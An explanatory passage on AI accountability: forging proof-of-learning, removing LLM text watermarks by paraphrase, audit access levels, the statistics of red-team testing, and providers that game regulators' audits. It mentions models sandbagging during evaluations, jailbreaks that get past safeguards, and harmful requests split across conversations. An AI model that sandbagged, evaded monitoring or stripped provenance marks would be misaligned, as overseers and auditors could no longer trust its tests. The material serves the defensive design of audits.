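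Proof-of-learning records the work of training. In the scheme that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues published in 2021, the owner regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also logs the settings, the random choices and the order of the data between one saved checkpoint and the next. A verifier picks some intervals, starts from the saved weights $W_t$, and repeats the recorded $k$ steps. It accepts an interval if the resulting weights $W'_{t+k}$ are close enough to those in the log:

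$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

The tolerance δ is needed because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so even an honest owner cannot reproduce the weights exactly. The verifier concentrates on the intervals with the largest changes, since a forger who has only the final model would need to hide a large change somewhere in the log. Jia and colleagues argued that faking the log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

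A year later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues forged valid proofs with much less computation, by constructing data that appeared to lead to the weights they wanted. Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom had designed the original scheme, replied in 2023 that a verifier could defeat the published forgeries by changing its settings. They then found forgeries that took even less computation and worked across settings, and concluded that a provably robust version would require solving open problems in learning theory. Anchoring the log during training can still help an honest owner, because a thief who obtains the finished model cannot backdate an anchor. Storage is a burden, however, since one checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

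### False claims of ownership

A dishonest accuser can use adversarial examples, the altered inputs of evasion attacks, to make an innocent company's model look like a copy of the accuser's. This is possible because an input that fools one model often fools others. The accuser registers a set of these inputs, with a timestamp, as its model's fingerprint. When another company later releases an independently trained model, the accuser demands a test, and the model produces the registered outputs.

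Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that common ownership schemes are vulnerable to false claims, and that an accuser can break the rules without the verifier noticing. They argue that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing adversarial examples that transfer between models, itself an unsolved problem. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims using one of the simplest techniques for making adversarial examples. It attributes the vulnerability to tests that check only whether two models behave alike, and proposes fingerprints that must produce a specific result fixed in advance. Timestamps protect only a company that registered its model before the false fingerprint was registered, so an early false registration threatens every company that registers later.

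A verifier can also run the registered inputs on several models known to be independent. If those models give the registered answers too, the match is not evidence against the suspect model. This check should expose crude forgeries, but an accuser could look for inputs that produce matching answers on the suspect model and not on the comparison models.

Genuine watermarks can also implicate the wrong party. Once a developer has revealed its secret triggers to win a dispute, anyone can train them into another model, which could link the developer to a harmful model it never made. A match is a good reason to ask both sides for their training records, but it is weak grounds for punishing either.

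### Which model wrote this?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are usually several acceptable choices for the next one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark that uses this choice. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, then makes the model more likely to choose a favoured one. Because the division changes at each step, the text does not favour the same few words throughout.

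Someone with the key can reconstruct each division and count the favoured tokens. If a passage has $T$ tokens, $g$ of them are favoured, and chance alone would make a share $\gamma$ of them favoured, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is favoured at each step, and the detector counts 130 favoured tokens. Chance would give about 100, so the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is the square root of 50, or about 7.1, so *z* is about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score this high.

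The score depends heavily on the passage's length. With the same 65% share of favoured tokens, a passage of 50 tokens scores only 2.1, and about one in 60 unmarked passages would score at least as high. A passage of 800 tokens scores 8.5. The formula also assumes the tokens are independent, so a detector has to avoid counting each repetition of a phrase as new evidence.

Favouring some tokens changes how often the model uses them. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) describes a "distortion-free" alternative that doesn't change the model's probabilities. The software normally uses random numbers to pick among the candidate words. A distortion-free watermark derives those numbers from the secret key and the preceding words, so they look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of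 pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows the digits could later recognise the game. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, while OpenAI and Mistral have developed their own methods.

These watermarking schemes need places where the model could have chosen a different word. Only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and Anthropic says its watermark has no choice to influence there. Computer code and short factual answers have the same problem. The bank's reply about penalties on a savings bond is close to the worst case, because it is perhaps thirty words long and the facts determine most of them.

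### Editing, paraphrase and forgery

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company's own tests of its method, textGrain, support this. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The target false-positive rate was 1%, or about one unmarked passage in 100. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics.

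Mistral reports finding 91–95% of marked 256-token passages at a stricter target of 0.1%, and in its own comparison it ranks its method ahead of textGrain. OpenAI had said that textGrain matched or exceeded everything else in a comparison OpenAI ran itself.

Light editing makes AI-generated text much harder to detect. According to Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper report, OpenAI's detection rate at 400 tokens fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

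The favoured-token scheme helps explain the steep drop, although textGrain differs in detail. In a simple version, the division of the vocabulary depends on the previous token, so replacing one token spoils its own score and that of the next token. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 56% of the scores remain intact (0.75 × 0.75). In the worked example, the surplus shrinks from 30 to about 17, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 2.4. If the division depends on more of the preceding tokens, each replacement spoils more scores.

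*Vaporizer* (2026) found that having another language model paraphrase the text was the most effective way to remove a watermark while keeping the text readable. The watermarking schemes it tested differed widely in robustness, and one that lets anyone check for the watermark failed against every attack. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a paraphrasing method that removed nearly all watermarks based on individual tokens. Watermarks based on the meaning of whole sentences survive paraphrasing better but take more computing to produce.

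Jonas Geiping, who helped develop the favoured-token scheme, is less pessimistic. He told Search Engine Journal that paraphrasing doesn't always remove a watermark, and that removing one from a long document takes more than light rewording. Still, CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark.

Forgers, by contrast, want a watermark on text that the model did not write. The survey cites a finding by Pang and colleagues that robust watermarks are inherently vulnerable to forgery. For example, the bank's chatbot might send a long, watermarked letter saying that early closure "will incur a penalty", and a customer might insert the word "not". The watermark cannot establish what the chatbot promised, because a mark that survives ordinary editing will survive this edit too, and the detector will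 still attribute the letter to the model.

### Signed content credentials

Content credentials, an open standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, attach a digitally signed note to a file, stating where the file came from and how someone created or edited it. The signature also covers a digest of the content, so it would reveal a change as small as an inserted word.

| | Text watermark | Content credential |
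|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the choice of words | In a signed note attached to the file |
| Who can check it | Someone with the key or access to a detector | Anyone with compatible software |
| What a valid mark shows | The model was probably involved | Which issuer signed the file, and that its signed content has not changed since |
| What removes it | Heavy rewriting or translation | Screenshots, conversion, or an upload that drops the note |
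| What a forger needs | The key, or marked text to alter | The signing key, or a way to have false information signed |

Since May 2026, OpenAI has used both credentials and invisible watermarks for images. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the credential carries more information, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. Text copied out of a chat window has no file to hold a credential, so it can be traced only through a watermark.

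### The duty to mark under Article 50

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply under the regulation that postponed the Act's logging duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material are exempt. Marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the editing results suggest that little may be feasible for text.

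The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. It normally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for files that can carry metadata. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and very short text, including many chatbot replies, needs no mark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, put the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

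By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signatories that provide AI systems promise not to deliberately strip existing metadata marks from material their systems transform. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, notes that these providers' terms must forbid users from stripping them too.

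The companies apply the rules differently. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide. OpenAI is introducing marks for ChatGPT users in the EU only, and lets business customers who build on its models decide whether to mark text. A missing mark is therefore almost no help in telling whether ChatGPT wrote a letter from outside the EU.

Both companies restrict their text detectors to approved organisations, and OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false positives. A public detector would also let someone keep rewriting a text until the mark disappeared. But the restriction means that a customer who receives a suspicious letter cannot check it herself.

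### When the weights are public

Most text watermarks come from the software that picks each token, which is separate from the model's weights. If a developer publishes the weights, users can run the model with their own software and leave the watermark out. Even on a hosted service, the watermark can depend on the user's settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control how it picks words.

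Signatures are also unreliable when a model runs on a user's own machine, because the user may be able to extract the signing key. The Code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys when local use makes handling them securely impossible.

One alternative is to train the model to produce the watermark by itself. A first draft of the Code suggested that open-weight models carry marks in their weights, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. Gu, Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can learn to write watermarked text without special software. However, the model lost this ability after further training on ordinary text, and anyone with the weights can do that training.

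The duty in Article 50(2) also falls on providers of AI systems. Developers that supply only a model may voluntarily sign the Code to make compliance easier for companies that build on their model. Neither the duty nor the Code applies to a fraudster who downloads the weights and runs them at home. If investigators could query the fraudster's adapted version, fingerprints might still show which published model it came from. That might not identify the fraudster, because thousands of other people may have downloaded the same weights.

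### From a model to a person

A positive result is less conclusive than the detector's error rate suggests. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 carry a watermark. A detector that finds 80% of marked essays and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones will flag 40 marked essays and nine or ten unmarked ones, so about a fifth of the flags will be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce that share but miss more of the marked essays.

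A genuine watermark also does not show what the model contributed to a text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the watermark regardless of who wrote the original. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper, told Fan that a watermark can serve as a lead in tracing a text but cannot determine how much of it is AI-generated.

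The mark also doesn't identify the user. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the person, organisation or conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a mark. If the fraudulent letter to the bank's customers carried Claude's mark, the police would have good reason to contact Anthropic. They would still need Anthropic's account records to look for a suspect, and then evidence of who was using the account.

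## What auditors can see and what adversarial tests prove

Investigators have to ask a provider for its account records, and auditors depend on the provider in much the same way for everything else about a model. The access the provider grants therefore limits what an audit can establish.

Suppose the company that trained the bank's language model claims that the model refuses to help with fraud, that it could not write working attack code even without its safeguards, and that the bank's version is the one outside testers examined. The company also says that its safety team approved the release and that it is not running a riskier model in private. An auditor would need more than one kind of access to check all of these claims.

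### Kinds of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of independent audits for "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose models are at most about a year behind the best available. The table applies the kinds of access the paper discusses to the developer's claims.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check | What stays unverified |
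|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own prompts | Whether the model helps with fraud in any of the tests | Whether a refusal comes from inability or from a safeguard |
| Partial, or grey-box | Extras such as the probabilities behind each word, versions without safety filters, and samples of logs | What the model can do unfiltered, and whether the company's own test results hold up when repeated | Anything outside the samples |
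| Full, or white-box | The weights, the model's internal activity, and freedom to retrain it | Whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill | Who approved the release, and what other models the company has |
| Documents and staff | Risk assessments, decision records, incident reports, computing records and interviews | Whether the safety team approved the release, and on what evidence | How the model actually behaves |

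Black-box access is weakest on the claim about attack code. If a tester asks for the code and the model refuses, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked the request. The difference matters because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguard will produce attack code only if the model has the skill to write it. Auditors can ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, to see how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed. Even that version might underperform on purpose during a test (sandbagging), which auditors are more likely to notice if they can examine the model's internals.

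To check whether a company followed its own release procedure, auditors need records of its decisions and interviews to find out whether staff work the way the records suggest. They can't determine this from the model, however much access they have. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should know who wrote each document and what incentives the writer had.

Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate to give auditors access, since someone could steal weights or trade secrets from an auditor's laptop. Other industries use "clean rooms", isolated environments where outsiders can examine confidential material without taking it away. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas of a chip to keep each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.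 Brundage and colleagues also want the environment to prevent the company from watching the tests, because a company that has seen them can prepare its next model to pass. If a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### Right about the model, wrong about the company

Auditors can be correct about everything they examined and still give people the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

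A developer usually has many models at once, including early previews, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything the public can use. If an audit tests only the flagship product, a good result is weak evidence about the others.

The product may also change after the audit. For example, a week after the auditors leave, the bank might start letting its chatbot close accounts.

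A system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still complete it in innocent-looking pieces across several, or as part of an agent that combines many tool calls. Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model can keep the overall risk low.

A developer that protects its public service well may still secure its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

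One proposal is to audit the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The audit would cover hardware because unexplained computing time may be the only sign of a model that auditors weren't told about.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit of that breadth could take three weeks or several years, and readers need to know which kind they are getting. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit supports and what the auditors accepted without checking. Their cost estimates are rough, and the readiness column gives their view as of January 2026.

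| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

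**AAL-1** covers one system. The auditors query several versions of it through the developer's API, with safety filters on and off, and can see the model's written reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to words. They run their own private tests for dangerous abilities, do limited red teaming, read selected internal documents and interview key staff. They should notice abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation.

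AAL-1 auditors also take the company's formal statements largely at face value, so their audit can't rule out any kind of intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably narrow sample conclusion, that three weeks of testing through the interface produced no evidence that the system can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Shortening this to "the model can't help hackers" omits the duration, the type of access and the words "reliably" and "novel".

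At **AAL-2**, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, remove safeguards to see what each contributes, inspect computing records and past incidents, and ask staff in several departments how decisions really get made. They also compare the statistical behaviour of the audited model with that of the one customers use. They can catch negligence, selective reporting of favourable test results, and a release that skipped a required check.

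An AAL-2 audit assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The statistical comparison therefore only has to catch accidental mismatches, which are much easier to detect than disguised ones. The audit could miss a secret training run or long-running concealment.

**AAL-3** is the first level at which auditors try to defeat deception. They have the weights of every model, the training data, and authority to investigate any system or decision. They follow major decisions as the company makes them and compare its computing power with its declared uses to expose large undisclosed training runs. These measures should rule out most concealment, but the auditors still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

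Some of the evidence for AAL-3 would be cryptographic "proof of training". Researchers have repeatedly forged proofs under proof-of-learning, an early scheme of this type, which helps explain why AAL-3 is not ready.

**AAL-4** assumes a company with ample resources that will take every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard from arms control and suggest that it might one day be used to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Tamper-evident logs would cover the company's infrastructure. These measures should detect even fairly small hidden training runs, but an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown weakness in long-studied cryptography could still defeat them.

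Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of the time at AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. So in January 2026 a company could not have bought an audit able to rule out deliberate deception on its part. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor who receives falsified answers may well pass them on in good faith.

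### How outsiders were testing frontier models

Most outside testing falls short even of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as any customer. Companies could influence when tests took place and what evaluators published, usually under confidential contracts. Some companies mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so outsiders could not ask them what they had done. Most tests measured what a model could do at one moment, and few examined the safeguards around it or how the company handled risk. Developers often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

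Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, so this classification is not fully independent. They also cite other recent examples. Outside reviewers examined the safety work behind OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model with public weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. A rival has the right expertise and little reason to be lenient, but it also has a stake in what the public comes to regard as normal for the industry.

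### What one successful attack proves, and what 300 failures prove

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems. These testers usually look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones into a serious one, rather than working through a list of requirements. Red teamers test models in the same way, and a single success is strong evidence against a claim about how a model behaves. If a tester gets the bank's chatbot to explain how to open an account under a false name, the claim that it never does so is false, even if it has refused thousands of times.

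The tester should keep the whole conversation, the model version and the settings so that others can reproduce the attack. They may need several tries, because a model's replies vary. A successful attack proves only that the flaw exists in the version tested. An attack on a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, shows what the model can do, but users of the deployed system may be unable to reach that ability.

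Failed attacks are harder to interpret. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none works. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

If all 300 attempts at an attack fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1% or higher, at most about one such test in twenty would produce no successes. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

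A 1% rate sounds low until someone tries repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The 95% in the middle column comes from the same equation as the tester's bound. A clean run of 300 tests can't rule out a weakness that an attacker would almost certainly find in 300 attempts, and a fraudster with a simple script can make that many in an evening. The bank could reduce this risk by limiting attempts. If it closed an account after five refused requests for help with fraud, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed from that account about 5% of the time, and would otherwise have to open another.

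The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. A tester who words each of ten ideas thirty ways has made 300 attempts, but the results may contain little more information than ten attempts would. Ten attempts that all fail are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. If an audit report gives only the total number of prompts, readers can't judge how independent the attempts were.

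### An attacker who adapts

The larger problem is that the calculation assumes a fixed success rate, whereas an attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. As an invented example, suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attacker learns enough from each refusal to add another 0.1 percentage points to the next attempt. The attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts would then be 99.5%, compared with about 10% at a fixed rate of 0.1%.

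After the first success, the original success rate hardly matters. The attacker can reuse the prompt, which may work nearly every time, and post it online for people with no skill. A test may therefore accurately measure the success rate of the tester's prompts and still be a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed a week later.

Security researchers have long objected to judging models by their average performance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed in 2021 that the parties to machine learning governance may care about the worst case, and that many established ways of evaluating models are therefore inadequate. Testing more prompts of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of the average but reveals little about the worst case. A better test gives skilled people time to adapt and lets them use any tools a real attacker would have. If they fail to make the model misbehave, that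 is far more informative than 300 refusals of prompts from a standard list, though it still doesn't prove the model is safe.

When adversarial testers find a flaw, the company can fix it and ask them to try again. Earlier tests that found nothing then count for less, because they tested a different version. Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, open this process to anyone. Some of the most useful testers may be people nobody invited, provided they have legal protection.

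### The US tests of hacking ability

Governments can get access that private testers cannot. A US executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order specifies that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence.

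According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the administration met its 60-day deadline for finalising the tests. The announcement came on 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still not public on 10 September.

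Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed benchmark of hacking ability might help hackers. But the public can't tell whether a model did well, whether the tests were any good, or whether a developer declined to take part. The government can question developers that volunteer, but the framework gives it no way to penalize those that don't. The tests also measure only what a model can do, which is part of what a bank would want to know before relying on the model's safeguards.

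The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is a drawback when the government has a model for 30 days at most.

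Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and they would rather not have one institution control all scrutiny of AI. Their model resembles financial auditing, in which private firms examine accounts while public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors.

### The audit duty in Illinois

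The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, makes private audits compulsory. The California and New York laws on which legislators largely modelled it have no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

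From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year. The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that meets both conditions later has 90 days before the duty begins.

The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no notes away. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods, and name the people who worked on it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and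 send the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The developer must write and follow its own framework, which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside testers. The Act lists the topics the framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the developer. It does not require the auditor to attack the model, and it does not specify a level of assurance. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework without finding out whether the framework was adequate.

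The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering only death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Fraud through a bank's chatbot falls far outside it. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal closely directs the model would seem to fall outside that part of the definition.

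Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. An embarrassing published report would probably deter a company with revenue above $500 million more than these penalties would, although the company makes the first round of redactions.

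### Who pays, who moves jobs, and who writes the checklist

An old objection to private auditing is that the audited company pays for it. An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a reason not to upset them, and Brundage and colleagues cite the failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning. At AAL-2, they would require auditors to spread their income across clients and disclose the terms of each engagement. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

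Illinois law makes auditors only partly independent of developers. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the prospect of being hired again may influence the auditor's judgment.

Auditors can be captured without any improper payment. Those who rely on a company's goodwill for access, or who hope to work there, may come to see its risks as the company does. Brundage and colleagues draw a related lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. They propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power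 to withdraw a firm's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

The waiting periods will be hard to impose at first. Illinois calls for auditors with access to technical experts in frontier model safety, and many of those experts presumably work for the developers. A strict waiting period would keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing just as the law creates demand for them.

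The box-ticking objection applies most directly to Illinois because a company can draft a framework that is easy to satisfy. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures, follow up problems outside the original plan and keep their tests private. They would make adversarial testing a core part of any audit of misuse or security. Giving auditors this freedom makes audits harder to compare, so they also want a standard process and report format. Findings would lapse once the system they describe has changed. Illinois audits are annual, and a developer may replace the model several times between them.

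## Audits of providers that manipulate their answers

A provider that knows what an auditor will check can fix only those things. Meta reportedly did this in Japan in 2024, when regulators upset about a flood of scam ads were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents about the company's response, and Interaksyon also published the Reuters article as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

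According to the documents, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find the fraudulent ads. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. One memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in the final week and none in the last four days. Japan never introduced the compulsory identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then used the tactic in other countries, with keyword lists for each "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

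A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removes such ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Meta did remove the ads, but regulators were using their search results as a sample of all ads. Once Meta had cleaned up those results, regulators could learn little from them about the other ads. Meta had estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

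A provider can give the auditor false answers. In 2019, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues studied an early version of this called *fairwashing*, in which a company justifies an unfair model's decisions with fair-looking explanations. Researchers now also use the word for altering the decisions that an auditor sees. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during tests.

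### How few answers a provider has to change

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's lending model treats two groups of applicants alike. It sends the bank 400 applications, 200 from each group, and compares the share of applications the model approves in each group. The difference between the two shares is the *demographic parity gap*, *d*. The bank passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance, ε.

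Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers a dishonest bank would have to change. Turning one approval into a rejection lowers that group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group. A change therefore has the most effect in the smaller group, which has $n_{\min}$ members, and even there it moves the gap by only $1/n_{\min}$. The number of changes, *m*, must satisfy

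$$m \ge (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

If the gap is one percentage point over the tolerance, the bank needs 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes to hide the excess. Hiding a ten-point excess takes 20 changes. Cheating is easier when the audit set contains few applications from one group. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from the smaller group, four changes could hide the same ten points.

The regulator can plant *canaries*, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. It might have sent the same applications through the bank's public website under ordinary names. If the bank's answer to a canary differs from the known answer, the regulator has caught it. Godinot and colleagues use *q* for the probability that the bank fails to recognise a canary and *k* for the number of canaries. For an audit set of *n* queries, the chance of detection is

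$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

With two changes among 400 answers, five canaries and *q* at 0.8, this is $1 - 0.996^5$, or about 2%. For even odds, the regulator would need 173 canaries, nearly half the audit set.

The formula also assumes the regulator knows what the deployed model really answers. Godinot and colleagues mention crowdsourced labels as an alternative, but those record what people consider the right answer. A genuine mistake by the model on a canary would then look like tampering by the bank.

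### Hiding the questions that count

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol called R²esPIR, which prevents the provider from learning which of its answers the auditor will use. It has three steps:

1. The regulator and the bank agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications.
2. The bank runs its model on all 2,000 and commits to the answers with a digest, so it can't change them later.
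3. The regulator picks 400 at random and looks up the answers by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method of reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry.

In simplified terms, the regulator sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the answer it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The bank combines this list with its table of answers without decrypting the list. When the regulator decrypts the result, it gets the answer it asked for and learns nothing about the others, so the bank reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit. After some preparation, a lookup takes about a millisecond in a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each.

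The bank now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, and even then it could be unlucky in the 400 that the regulator draws. A standard result on random samples, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the gap in the audit set, $d_S$, is likely to stray from the gap in the candidate set, $d_C$:

$$\Pr(|d_S - d_C| \ge \gamma) \le 4\,e^{-\gamma^2 n_{\min}/2}$$

If the bank will accept a probability δ of failing, it can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for γ, the sampling margin. It then has to bring the gap among the candidates down to the tolerance minus that margin. Where the smaller group has $N_{\min}$ members in the candidate set, this takes

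$$m = \left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

With equal groups and a 95% target for passing, the sampling margin is about 0.209, so hiding a one-point excess takes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 changes. Five canaries would then catch the bank 37% of the time, compared with 2% when it knew the audit set.

### A bank that accepts even odds

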